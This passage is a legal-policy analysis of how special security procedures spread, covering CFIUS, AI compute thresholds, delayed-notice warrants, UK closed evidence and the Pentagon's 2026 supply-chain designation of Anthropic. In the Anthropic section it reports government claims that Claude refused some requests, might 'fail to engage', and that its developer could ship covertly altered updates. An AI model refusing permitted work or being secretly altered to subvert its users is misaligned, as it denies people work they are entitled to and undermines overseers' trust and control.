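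Some of the businesses involved seem to have little to do with national security. The committee received a declaration about a bakery or tortilla business in 2024 and a notice about a child care company in 2025. Most filings are voluntary, so these don't show that officials thought either business was dangerous. Companies have a good reason to file, because the government can reopen a cleared deal only in special circumstances, such as a false statement. The committee cleared 67% of the 2025 deals in the first stage. A harmless deal that spends 30 days in a confidential process has still gone through a special procedure, but the burden is much smaller than an order to sell the company.

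### National security creep, and the reply that the dangers grew

Eichensehr and Hwang call this growth "national security creep", meaning the recent expansion of security review so that governments can intervene in more cross-border deals than ever before. The term covers the spread of similar committees to other countries and new US limits on investment in China.

They attribute this to governments merging economic security with national security. The Trump and Biden administrations both adopted the slogan that economic security is national security. Once officials accept it, a threat to an important industry can justify the same powers as a threat to a naval base. The usual political restraints are also weak here. Congress normally oversees how the executive uses its powers, but here it has been pressing the executive to use them more, and the two parties agree about China. The committee's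 secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to object.

Defenders of the expansion reply that the dangers themselves had grown. Congress declared in FIRRMA that "the national security landscape has shifted in recent years". Takiguchi lists the reasons for the reform. Commercial inventions had gained more military uses, and companies had gathered a great deal of personal data that a foreign government could exploit. Investors were also taking minority stakes that the committee could not review, and it suspected that some had structured their deals to avoid review. China had also announced a plan to dominate strategic industries.

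The reply is persuasive for several of the new categories. An investor with a 10% stake and access to technical files can leak as much as an owner can, and a rule limited to takeovers would miss that investor. The Grindr order is also defensible if the app exposed officials to blackmail. The argument is much weaker for technological leadership. Almost any advanced industry contributes to it, and the harm may be decades away, so officials can invoke it against nearly any deal they dislike. Takiguchi similarly argues that economic claims in general are easier to make than claims about terrorism because the risks are less imminent.

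Three of the four conditions for spread are easy to find in this history. The procedure departs from the normal standard, Congress and the committee extended it, and the existing regime made each extension easier. The fourth condition, that the danger is missing from the new cases, is much harder to establish. Eichensehr and Hwang decline to say whether the expansion was justified, partly because the government keeps its reasons secret and partly because there is no agreement on what national security requires. The record is strong evidence that the category grew but only weak evidence that the committee now acts against harmless deals.

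The committee has recently made its trigger somewhat less vague. In July 2026 the Treasury opened a website with a risk matrix and tools for consulting the committee before filing, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). Companies can now get some idea of what worries the committee before they sign a deal.

### What Ralls won in court

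Only one company has obtained a court ruling on these powers. Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small companies in March 2012 to build wind farms in Oregon, in or near restricted airspace used by the Navy. It notified the committee after the purchase. The committee stopped construction and largely kept Ralls off the sites. In September Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies, and Ralls sued.

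The trial court dismissed the claim that Obama had exceeded his powers, because Congress had barred review of the president's actions. It also held that Ralls had no constitutionally protected property right, since it had bought the companies knowing that the president might undo the deal. In 2014 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reversed the second holding. It ruled that the government must tell an affected company about the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government had done none of this, which the court called "a clear constitutional violation". The judges added that they did not know whether a fairer process would have changed Obama's mind.

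The committee now sends companies a "Ralls letter" with an unclassified summary of the risks and the evidence, typically a few days before it acts. This helps a company if the committee has, for example, misidentified one of its shareholders. But the company still cannot see the classified evidence, and it may not have even these rights if the government blocks the deal before it closes, because the ruling depended on Ralls already owning the wind farms.

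The company also cannot ask a judge to decide whether the deal threatens national security. That question matters most for widening the definition of what is dangerous, because a company in an unfamiliar industry will usually want to argue that its business has nothing to do with the danger Congress had in mind. Ralls settled its case and sold the wind farms without getting an answer to that question.

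Two cases from 2021 suggest that a court would sometimes have sided with the company. The Defense Department had put Xiaomi, a phone maker, and Luokung, which sells mapping and navigation technology, on a list of firms linked to China's military, and Americans could not invest in listed firms. Congress had left ordinary judicial review in place for these listings. Judges found the evidence thin and suspended both. In Luokung's case, the evidence included a few innocuous facts from company press releases.

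*National Security Creep in Cross-Border Investments* (Eichensehr and Hwang 2022) describes three ways judges could respond as such claims multiply. They could keep deferring to the government, become more skeptical of all its security claims, or become more skeptical only of the economic ones. The 2021 rulings are early evidence against continued deference, but judges can be skeptical only where they have the power to review the government's decisions. An AI developer under an export-control order is closer to Ralls's position than to Xiaomi's, because export controls are exempt from ordinary court review.

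### Thresholds based on training compute

AI laws often use technical triggers, which can come to cover more systems without officials reinterpreting the wording. The most common trigger is the amount of compute used to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier models uses 10^26, as did Biden's 2023 AI order, which required developers to report on models above that threshold until Trump revoked it in January 2025.

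The number stays fixed while developers use more computing power every year. Suppose a developer trains its best model with 10^24 operations, one-tenth of the EU threshold, and quadruples that amount each year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for leading models was growing by four to five times a year, so the rate is realistic for a company that keeps pace with them. After *t* years the developer uses 4^*t* times as much as it did at the start, and it reaches the threshold when 4^*t* = 10. Taking logarithms gives

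*t* = ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 2.303 / 1.386 ≈ 1.7 years.

The developer would reach 10^26 after another 1.7 years. If it only doubled its compute each year, it would need 3.3 years to reach the EU threshold. The calculation doesn't measure what the model can do. If the developer were building a translation system that is no help to anyone planning an attack, it would still cross the threshold on the same day.

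Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that between 103 and 306 models will cross the line of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will cross the 10^26 line (both 90% intervals). Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Kumar and Manning also expect each year to add more models than the year before, so a category that regulators designed for a few exceptional models would eventually include a large part of the industry.

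This growth does not yet count as spread. A developer that crosses the EU or California threshold takes on more duties but keeps its normal rights of appeal. That would change if a government attached a special procedure to the same threshold. The US came close in January 2025, when Biden's Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required licenses to send the weights of the largest closed models to much of the world. The rule used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. If the rule had survived, rising compute alone would have brought more models each year under a law with almost no court review.

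One remedy is to let the threshold move. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models would qualify each year through 2028 if regulators covered only those within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. But a dangerous model would drop out of the category once other developers had trained much larger ones, even though it would be as capable as before.

### Dangerous models below the line

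A compute threshold can also miss models that deserve attention. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these figures, a standard estimate of training compute, is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Nobody has shown that R1 was catastrophically dangerous, but a model with dangerous skills could take just as little compute to train.

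Specialized models raise the same problem. A model that designs proteins or viral genomes can be far smaller than a general chatbot yet more useful to someone making a biological weapon. Biden's order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of the general threshold.

Better training methods widen the gap over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 a little over two years from now. A fixed threshold therefore increasingly covers harmless models and misses capable ones.

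Correcting one of these errors can also make the other worse. A regulator who learns that a dangerous model was trained with less compute than the threshold will be tempted to lower it. Lowering the EU threshold to 10^24 would cover DeepSeek's V3, but it would also cover every other model trained with that much compute, most of which would be ordinary by now. The EU can avoid this because the Commission can designate a single small model without changing the threshold.

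### Which threshold could widen unseen

The NSA's classified benchmark for covered frontier models avoids much of this problem. It measures what a model can do to computer networks, so it should cover a small, dangerous model but not a large, harmless one. If the NSA kept the test and the passing score constant, the category would grow only as more models acquired the skills that originally worried officials.

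Outsiders cannot check that it does. The NSA could let weaker models qualify by lowering the required score, or by giving models more time, better tools or easier targets. Either change could be sensible, since attackers also get better tools. Even a developer that knew its own result would struggle to tell whether its model had improved or the test had changed.

The EU threshold can also come to cover more models, but the change is publicly visible. Researchers can forecast years ahead how coverage will grow as compute rises. To change the number itself, the Commission must publish a legal act, and the European Parliament and the member states then have at least three months to object.

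The Commission has not changed the EU compute threshold, which lawmakers adopted in 2024. California's is also unchanged, and from January 2027 a state agency will advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definition. Anyone can confirm that neither threshold has changed. There is no public sign that the NSA has altered its benchmark, which was only months old by the end of 2026, but a change would probably not be visible to the public. So there is no known case in which officials lowered an AI threshold to cover weaker models.

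CFIUS shows that a government can narrow this gap without revealing secrets. It keeps individual filings confidential, but Congress requires it to publish yearly totals by industry and country, along with the number of investigations and presidential decisions. Most of what outsiders know about its growth comes from those totals. Executive Order 14409 requires no such report. If the NSA published how many models it tested each year and how many qualified, a sudden jump would at least prompt Congress to ask whether the models had become more dangerous or the test had become easier to meet.

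## Using a special power for a different purpose

Yearly totals are less helpful when officials start using a power for a different purpose without changing its wording. When CFIUS took on new kinds of deals, somebody had to claim that those deals endangered national security. But officials who reuse an existing power often don't need to claim anything new. The old law is broad enough to cover their problem, and it is quicker than the normal procedure.

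### What counts as function creep

Scholars who study surveillance call this kind of change "function creep". *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Koops notes that most authors use the term without explaining it.

The definition separates function creep from ordinary growth. Suppose a city installs cameras to charge drivers a toll. If it later builds more toll roads and photographs ten times as many cars, that is growth, because the system still does the same job. It becomes function creep if the police begin to search the photographs to find out who drove to a demonstration, even if the cameras take no more pictures than before. The effect on drivers is different in kind, though the change can look like more of the same because officials were already looking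 up license plates. The change is "contestable" because people can reasonably disagree about whether the new job is proper, and calling it creep is a way to demand that debate.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that definitions like this one make repurposing sound exceptional. Algorithmic systems can always take on new functions, so people should expect them to. Laws are similar, because legislators cannot foresee every case and usually write in general terms. It is therefore worth checking what a law originally allowed before accusing officials of stretching it. One of the best-known American examples looks much less clear when compared with what the law originally allowed.

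### Secret searches after September 2001

American police normally have to tell people that they have searched their homes. With a delayed-notice warrant, agents can search a house or office in secret and tell the owner later. Owners cannot challenge a search until they know about it. The U.S. Code limits the delay to 30 days, but a judge can set a longer one if the facts justify it and can then extend it, usually by up to 90 days at a time. Some warrants also let agents take evidence. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) reports that police often stage these seizures to look like burglaries, so that a drug dealer will blame a rival gang.

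Congress authorized these warrants in the USA Patriot Act, passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Justice Department presented the act as a set of new tools against terrorism. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, told Congress that the warrants were an "invaluable tool to fight terrorism", according to the ACLU's *A Tool in the Government's War on Privacy?* (2011). Officials also said they would use them rarely.

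The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, later published figures that seemed to disprove this. It counted 47 of these searches between September 2001 and April 2003, 3,970 requests in 2010 and 11,129 in 2013. Only 51 of the 2013 requests, less than 0.5%, concerned terrorism. The ACLU had found a similar pattern in the 2010 figures, with 37 terrorism cases and 76% of the warrants issued for drug investigations.

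The law professor Orin Kerr thought the EFF had misread the later numbers. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why the EFF -- and then others -- probably misunderstood the numbers*, he explained that before the Patriot Act, the FBI routinely obtained emails with a subpoena and put tracking devices on cars without asking a judge. By 2013 it had to get warrants for both. Those warrants generally came without immediate notice, so they were probably counted with secret searches of homes. Part of the increase may therefore reflect stronger privacy protection. Witmer-Rich first read the figures as the EFF did, but concluded after further research that they mixed physical searches with email searches, phone tracking and GPS tracking, and that nobody could separate them.

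The counts also differ because the EFF's early figure is for searches, while "total requests" in the official reports include requests to extend an earlier delay. In fiscal year 2016, extensions made up 40% of the 15,241 requests reported in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*.

These objections weaken the claim that secret searches of buildings have risen sharply, but they do much less to weaken the claim that investigators use the power mainly for ordinary crime. Witmer-Rich thinks the 2006 figures, from before the other kinds of warrant became common, probably counted searches of homes and businesses. Judges issued about 174 of these warrants that year. Three-quarters were for drug cases, and none were for terrorism. The terrorism share reached 1.4% in 2007 and stayed below 1% for the next four years.

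However, Congress never limited the power to terrorism. The statute applies to searches for evidence of any federal crime and allows delayed notice when immediate notice would do harm, for example by prompting a suspect to destroy evidence, which can easily happen in a drug case. Senator Orrin Hatch said in 2001 that police across the country already used such warrants and that the bill only codified the practice. Witmer-Rich disputes that the bill only codified it, because Congress chose the less demanding of at least two standards that courts had applied. But Hatch was right that the practice already existed, since a federal appeals court had ruled on it in 1986.

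The warrants are therefore a poor example of officials stretching a law. Congress wrote a general police power, and politicians defended it by talking about terrorism, which probably made it easier to pass. The drug cases would have surprised only someone who had read the speeches but not the statute. An AI bill that its sponsors promote as protection against catastrophe could surprise people in the same way if its text covers every AI system.

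In fiscal year 2023, judges reported 26,315 requests for the warrants, more than twice the EFF's total for 2013. Of these, 16,987 were for new warrants and 9,328 were for extensions, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Judges denied 73 of the requests for new warrants. Drug offenses accounted for 72% of the warrants, followed by fraud with 6%. Growth in new warrants seems to have stopped some years earlier, because the Administrative Office's figures for 2019 imply that judges granted about 18,000 that year.

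The reports sort the requests by offense and court district but not by type of search, so Congress still cannot learn from them how often agents secretly enter homes. Witmer-Rich proposed changing the reporting rule to fix this. Yearly totals for classified AI tests would have the same weakness if they did not separate reviews of new frontier models from repeat tests of old ones.

### The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

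In 2026 the Pentagon used a security power against the AI company Anthropic, and in this case the question of purpose reached the courts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision.

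In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon replied that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Both sides also made their case in public.

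On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, as a company essential to national security, to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. About an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

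### Two laws against sabotage

Hegseth relied on two laws, section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41. Congress passed the first after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into classified military networks, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The second comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the department keep a supplier out of sensitive systems faster and more quietly than ordinary procurement law allows.

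There is a clear case for reducing notice if the supplier may be a front for a foreign intelligence agency. A warning would give it time to hide what it had done, and a foreign agency may have no constitutional right to a hearing. Section 3252 instead requires checks inside the government. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and explain the alternatives to committees of Congress. The department's rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

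| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the company | No hearing beforehand, and the department may limit what it discloses | Notice and a chance to respond, which the secretary can postpone by finding an urgent national security interest |
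| Court review | No bid protest, the usual challenge to a contract decision, where the department limits disclosure; Anthropic could still sue in a district court | A petition directly to the federal appeals court in Washington |

Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, but judges could examine the government's reasons in both. They could hardly have examined its reasons for the June export-control order.

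### What the two courts decided

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the section 3252 designation was unlawful, both in what it claimed and in how Hegseth had made it. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote it three days after Hegseth had announced the result. The under secretary for intelligence had not assessed the risk, and the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

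According to the memo, Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version first. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same thing. The government's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company, partly because of what Anthropic had said to the press.

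Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and violated its right to due process. On due process, she reasoned that the Pentagon had misunderstood how much control Anthropic had over installed models, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had told it about the memo. She added that the government had shown no urgency that would justify not telling it. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

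Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

By contrast, in the section 4713 case, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that had decided the Ralls case, refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

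Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of the 2018 law. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a way for Anthropic to "manipulate" the product. In its view, the law does not require a bad motive, because the word "manipulate" does not always imply one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the court distinguished section 3252 as a narrower law. The two rulings therefore do not directly contradict each other on what the statutes mean.

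The majority also thought the Pentagon had real grounds for concern. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that a defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. He rejected the speech claim because, in his view, Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI policy. He also found no due process violation, since the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its decision and reasons and let it respond afterwards.

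Some of this evidence is weak. The refusals that Lin examined involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

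Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

The two sides disagree mainly about what the danger was. If it was sabotage, Hegseth's ultimatum makes little sense, because signing a contract would not stop a company from secretly sabotaging its software. The ultimatum then looks like an attempt to win a negotiation with a power meant for use against spies. If the danger was the restrictions themselves, the ultimatum was consistent, because accepting "all lawful uses" would have removed them. The majority took the second view. The phrase "any person" supports that view as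 far as domestic companies are concerned, but the rest of the definition fits it less well. If any deliberate limit on a product counts as manipulation, Congress had little reason to mention sabotage and malicious functions separately.

There is also a good argument that the Pentagon didn't need either law. An army can reasonably refuse to depend on software that may not carry out an order, and it can buy from another supplier. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The government told Lin that ordinary procurement rules would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor, but she noted that the memo never mentioned this problem and that the ordinary rules appear to address it.

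On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that can reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also objects to the majority's finding that a hearing beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's mind. In Ralls, by contrast, the court ordered a fairer process even though the judges could not tell whether it would have mattered. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Because Anthropic has won only one of its two cases, military contractors must still keep Claude out of their Pentagon work.

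### A security power used on an AI company

The designation does not show that rules for catastrophic-risk AI have spread. Neither law is about AI, and Hegseth used both three months before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Pentagon complained that Claude might refuse to do something, not that it was too dangerous to release.

The case shows that officials have used a security power with reduced notice against an AI company in a dispute that began over contract terms. Judged by the conditions for spread, it clearly departs from normal procedure, because Anthropic had no chance to answer the memo before the designation took effect. The older laws also gave Hegseth a faster and harsher option than ordinary procurement rules would have. Whether the original danger was missing depends on which court is right. Lin found no reason to suspect sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit held that the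 2018 law covers more than sabotage.

The different results also suggest that the wording of a special power affects how easily officials can reuse it. Hegseth had much the same facts under both laws, but he lost under the one that requires an adversary and won under the one that refers to "any person". This is only one pair of cases, with different judges, and the second ruling could still change on rehearing. But it fits the history of delayed-notice warrants, which were discussed in speeches about terrorism even though the law's text covered crime in general.

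According to a law firm's analysis, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government could now use the 2018 law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. In principle, that includes makers of everyday AI. Suppose the résumé firm sold its tool to the Pentagon after training it to refuse to rank applicants by age. On the majority's reading, the firm would have manipulated its product, whatever its motive. Hegseth would still have to find a significant risk to national security, which is hard to imagine for a hiring tool. But if he made that finding and called it urgent, the firm could dispute it only after losing the contract.

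## Copying special procedures into later laws

Hegseth relied on laws that Congress had already passed. A special procedure can also spread to new cases when drafters copy a clause from an older law into a new one. They often do this, because a clause that has already passed a committee saves them work and argument. But the clause may have made sense only for the danger that the first legislature had in mind.

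### How one law makes the next more likely

Critics often call the copying of special procedures into later laws a slippery slope, and defenders often answer that slippery slopes are a fallacy. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) describes many separate ways one decision could in practice make another more likely. Several of them could explain why legislators copy a special procedure.

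An earlier law can make a later one cheaper to carry out. Registering guns, for example, would make it easier to confiscate them later, because the police would know who owned one. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a secure system for confidential reports costs a state $10 million, plus $1 million for each kind of AI it covers, and legislators think confidential reports on hiring tools are worth $3 million. They would reject a system for hiring tools alone, which would cost $11 million. Once the state has built the system for frontier models, adding hiring tools costs only $1 million, so they would accept, even though they value the reports no more than before. A budget estimate or committee report that cites the state's existing staff or systems as a reason for an extension would be evidence of this mechanism.

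The first law can also change what people think is acceptable. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* argues that people tend to assume the reasons behind an existing rule are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on those reasons. The effect depends on how people remember the reasons. If a frontier law hid test details from hackers, that would be no reason to hide a bias test, but a legislator who remembers only that "AI companies need confidentiality" might hide one anyway. Some advocates count on this effect. Volokh quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favored a total gun ban and valued a ban on assault weapons mainly because it would get the public used to regulation. Evidence of the effect would be speeches that cite the earlier law as proof that the idea is sound, or polls that shifted after it passed.

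Legislators may also extend a special procedure in steps that each seem too small to fight over. For example, an exemption for one kind of record might grow to cover three kinds, then five. To show that this had happened, a researcher would need to find a series of little-debated amendments that together produced something legislators would have rejected as a single proposal.

A fourth possibility is that a special procedure spreads because the original rule is too hard to administer. Volokh recalls in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test hard to apply. An agency that has to separate dangerous AI documents from ordinary ones, page by page, might similarly ask the legislature to make them all confidential. Evidence for this would be the agency's complaints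 about its workload.

One law can follow another without being caused by it. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that the commission's concern about cigarette machines would lead to a ban on smoking in public places. Volokh points out in *Slippery Slope Arguments* that the commission later passed such a ban. The rule on cigarette machines may have helped, but opinion was turning against smoking anyway.

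### Secret evidence in British courts

Britain has copied one secrecy procedure, the closed material procedure, from law to law since 1997. One side, usually the government, shows some of its evidence to the judge but not to the other side or that side's lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and argues for the excluded person. After seeing it, the advocate normally cannot discuss the case with that person, so if the secret evidence is that a man was in Kabul on a certain day, the advocate cannot ask him where he was.

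Parliament first adopted the procedure for the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), which hears appeals from people the government wants to deport on national security grounds. It improved on the earlier system, in which these people could only go before a panel that advised the minister. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 1996 that this gave them too little protection.

Parliament then reused the procedure against terrorism suspects who were not facing deportation. In 2005 it allowed closed evidence in cases about control orders, which let the government restrict, without a criminal trial, where suspects lived and whom they met. In 2011 it replaced the orders with a milder version but continued to allow closed evidence.

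The next attempt to extend the procedure, to ordinary damages claims, failed at first. Former Guantánamo Bay detainees sued the British government for damages, alleging that its intelligence agencies were complicit in their mistreatment, and the government wanted to defend itself with closed evidence. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not adopt the procedure in such claims and that Parliament would have to decide whether to allow it.

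Parliament extended closed material procedure through the Justice and Security Act 2013. According to the UK Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, the Act covers any civil case in the High Court, the Court of Appeal, Scotland's Court of Session or the Supreme Court, including damages claims and challenges to government decisions. A party can ask for closed evidence for the first time on appeal. The Act excludes criminal cases, although judges have had to decide which cases count as criminal. It also sent disputes about some citizenship and exclusion decisions to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC).

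Ouseley calls the 2013 change an extension of procedures that already existed, "notably in SIAC", so there is little doubt that the earlier regime helped cause the later one. It probably also helped that the change required less new work, because by 2013 Britain already had experienced special advocates, an office to support them and judges used to closed hearings. Small unnoticed steps may explain some earlier extensions but not this one, because the Supreme Court had forced the government to make its case in public. The government published a consultation paper in October 2011 and then defended the bill in Parliament.

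### "No justice at all"

The government's argument began with public interest immunity, which courts otherwise use to protect secrets. Under this rule, a judge can exclude sensitive material from a case, and then neither side can use it. If the government needs the material to defend itself, it must either reveal the material or pay to settle a claim it might have won. Ministers could not waive the immunity when it suited them, because the courts had held that they had a duty to claim it. The government also worried that the public would treat a settlement as an admission of guilt, and that some of the money would fund terrorism.

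Excluding evidence can also hurt claimants. A document that proves their case may be excluded with the rest, and the case can end without any finding on a serious allegation against the intelligence services. The government therefore presented the choice as "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all".

The slogan overstates the argument. Ouseley describes the choice as one between two imperfect kinds of justice, because courts could still try some cases without the secret material. But the government was right that judges were unlikely to let the material in. Judges could order disclosure if the needs of justice outweighed the need for secrecy, but even people who preferred the old system accepted that no judge had ever done so with national security material.

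A better objection is that closed procedures favour the government. When a judge excludes a document, neither side can use it, but in a closed procedure the government can win with a document that the claimant has never seen and cannot answer. Most special advocates opposed the plan for this reason, and in their joint response to the 2011 consultation they called closed procedures inherently unfair. The advantage matters more in a damages claim, where the government is defending its own conduct, than in SIAC.

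Whether the 2013 Act counts as spread depends on which danger the procedure was originally meant to address. If the danger was that intelligence would leak, a damages claim carries the same risk, and the original justification still applied when Parliament extended the procedure. If the danger was the person, as it was when the government wanted to deport suspected terrorists, many claimants pose no such danger. The first reading fits the procedure better, because courts hide evidence to protect sources, who are at risk whoever sees it. Al Rawi and the 2013 Act are therefore strong evidence that legislators copy special procedures, but weaker evidence that they copy them to cases where the danger is missing.

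Two smaller developments look more like spread. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the High Court could consider closed material when reviewing a magistrate's decision to issue a warrant, even though no statute expressly allowed this. Magistrates issue warrants for many ordinary crimes. The Family Division of the High Court can also use closed material without a statute. But SIAC probably did not cause the warrant ruling. The magistrate had heard only one side, and the High Court could not tell whether the decision was lawful without seeing the material the magistrate had seen.

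### Broad power, limited use

The Act required an independent review as soon as practicable after its first five years, which ended in June 2018. The government did not announce Ouseley's appointment until February 2021, and the report came out in November 2022. He could examine how the procedure worked but not whether Parliament should have adopted it. His terms of reference also excluded SIAC cases, closed procedures under other statutes, and closed procedures that judges allow without a statute. The report therefore does not give a total for the use of secret evidence across British law.

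Under the 2013 Act, almost any civil dispute in the higher courts could involve closed evidence, but Ouseley's report shows that few do. Its schedule of every such case begun in the five years it covers fills fewer than 20 pages, while the High Court receives many thousands of claims a year. The Act also lets a minister sign a certificate that blocks disclosure when someone asks the government for secret documents to support a claim against a third party. A court can review the certificate, but government lawyers told Ouseley that no court had yet done so.

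Low use is reassuring, but it does not show whether the procedure is fair to the people in those cases. Special advocates and others sent Ouseley their concerns about how it worked, and he made recommendations in response. One problem was that the Act may apply to cases in the Family Division, which has no court rules for it. Some respondents misread a question in his call for evidence and feared that the government planned to extend closed procedures again. He replied that the question referred only to the 2013 extension.

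### The secrecy clauses in three frontier AI laws

US states have begun to copy secrecy clauses about AI. The first law was California's SB 53 of September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

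All three laws make large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They also let developers withhold some information from the public.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers may redact | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Same | Same |
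| What they must do in return | Describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years | Same | Same |
| Confidential reports to the state | Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Records exempt from public-records law | Incident reports, internal-use risk reports and whistleblower reports | Incident reports, internal-use risk reports and any report passed to another agency | Incident reports, internal-use risk reports, whistleblower reports, unredacted audits and auditors' papers |
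| Anonymized yearly report on incidents, for the governor and legislature | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

New York copied California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and lawmakers had agreed to amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the amendments replaced much of the act's text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the revenue threshold is now the same as California's and that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, California's limit.

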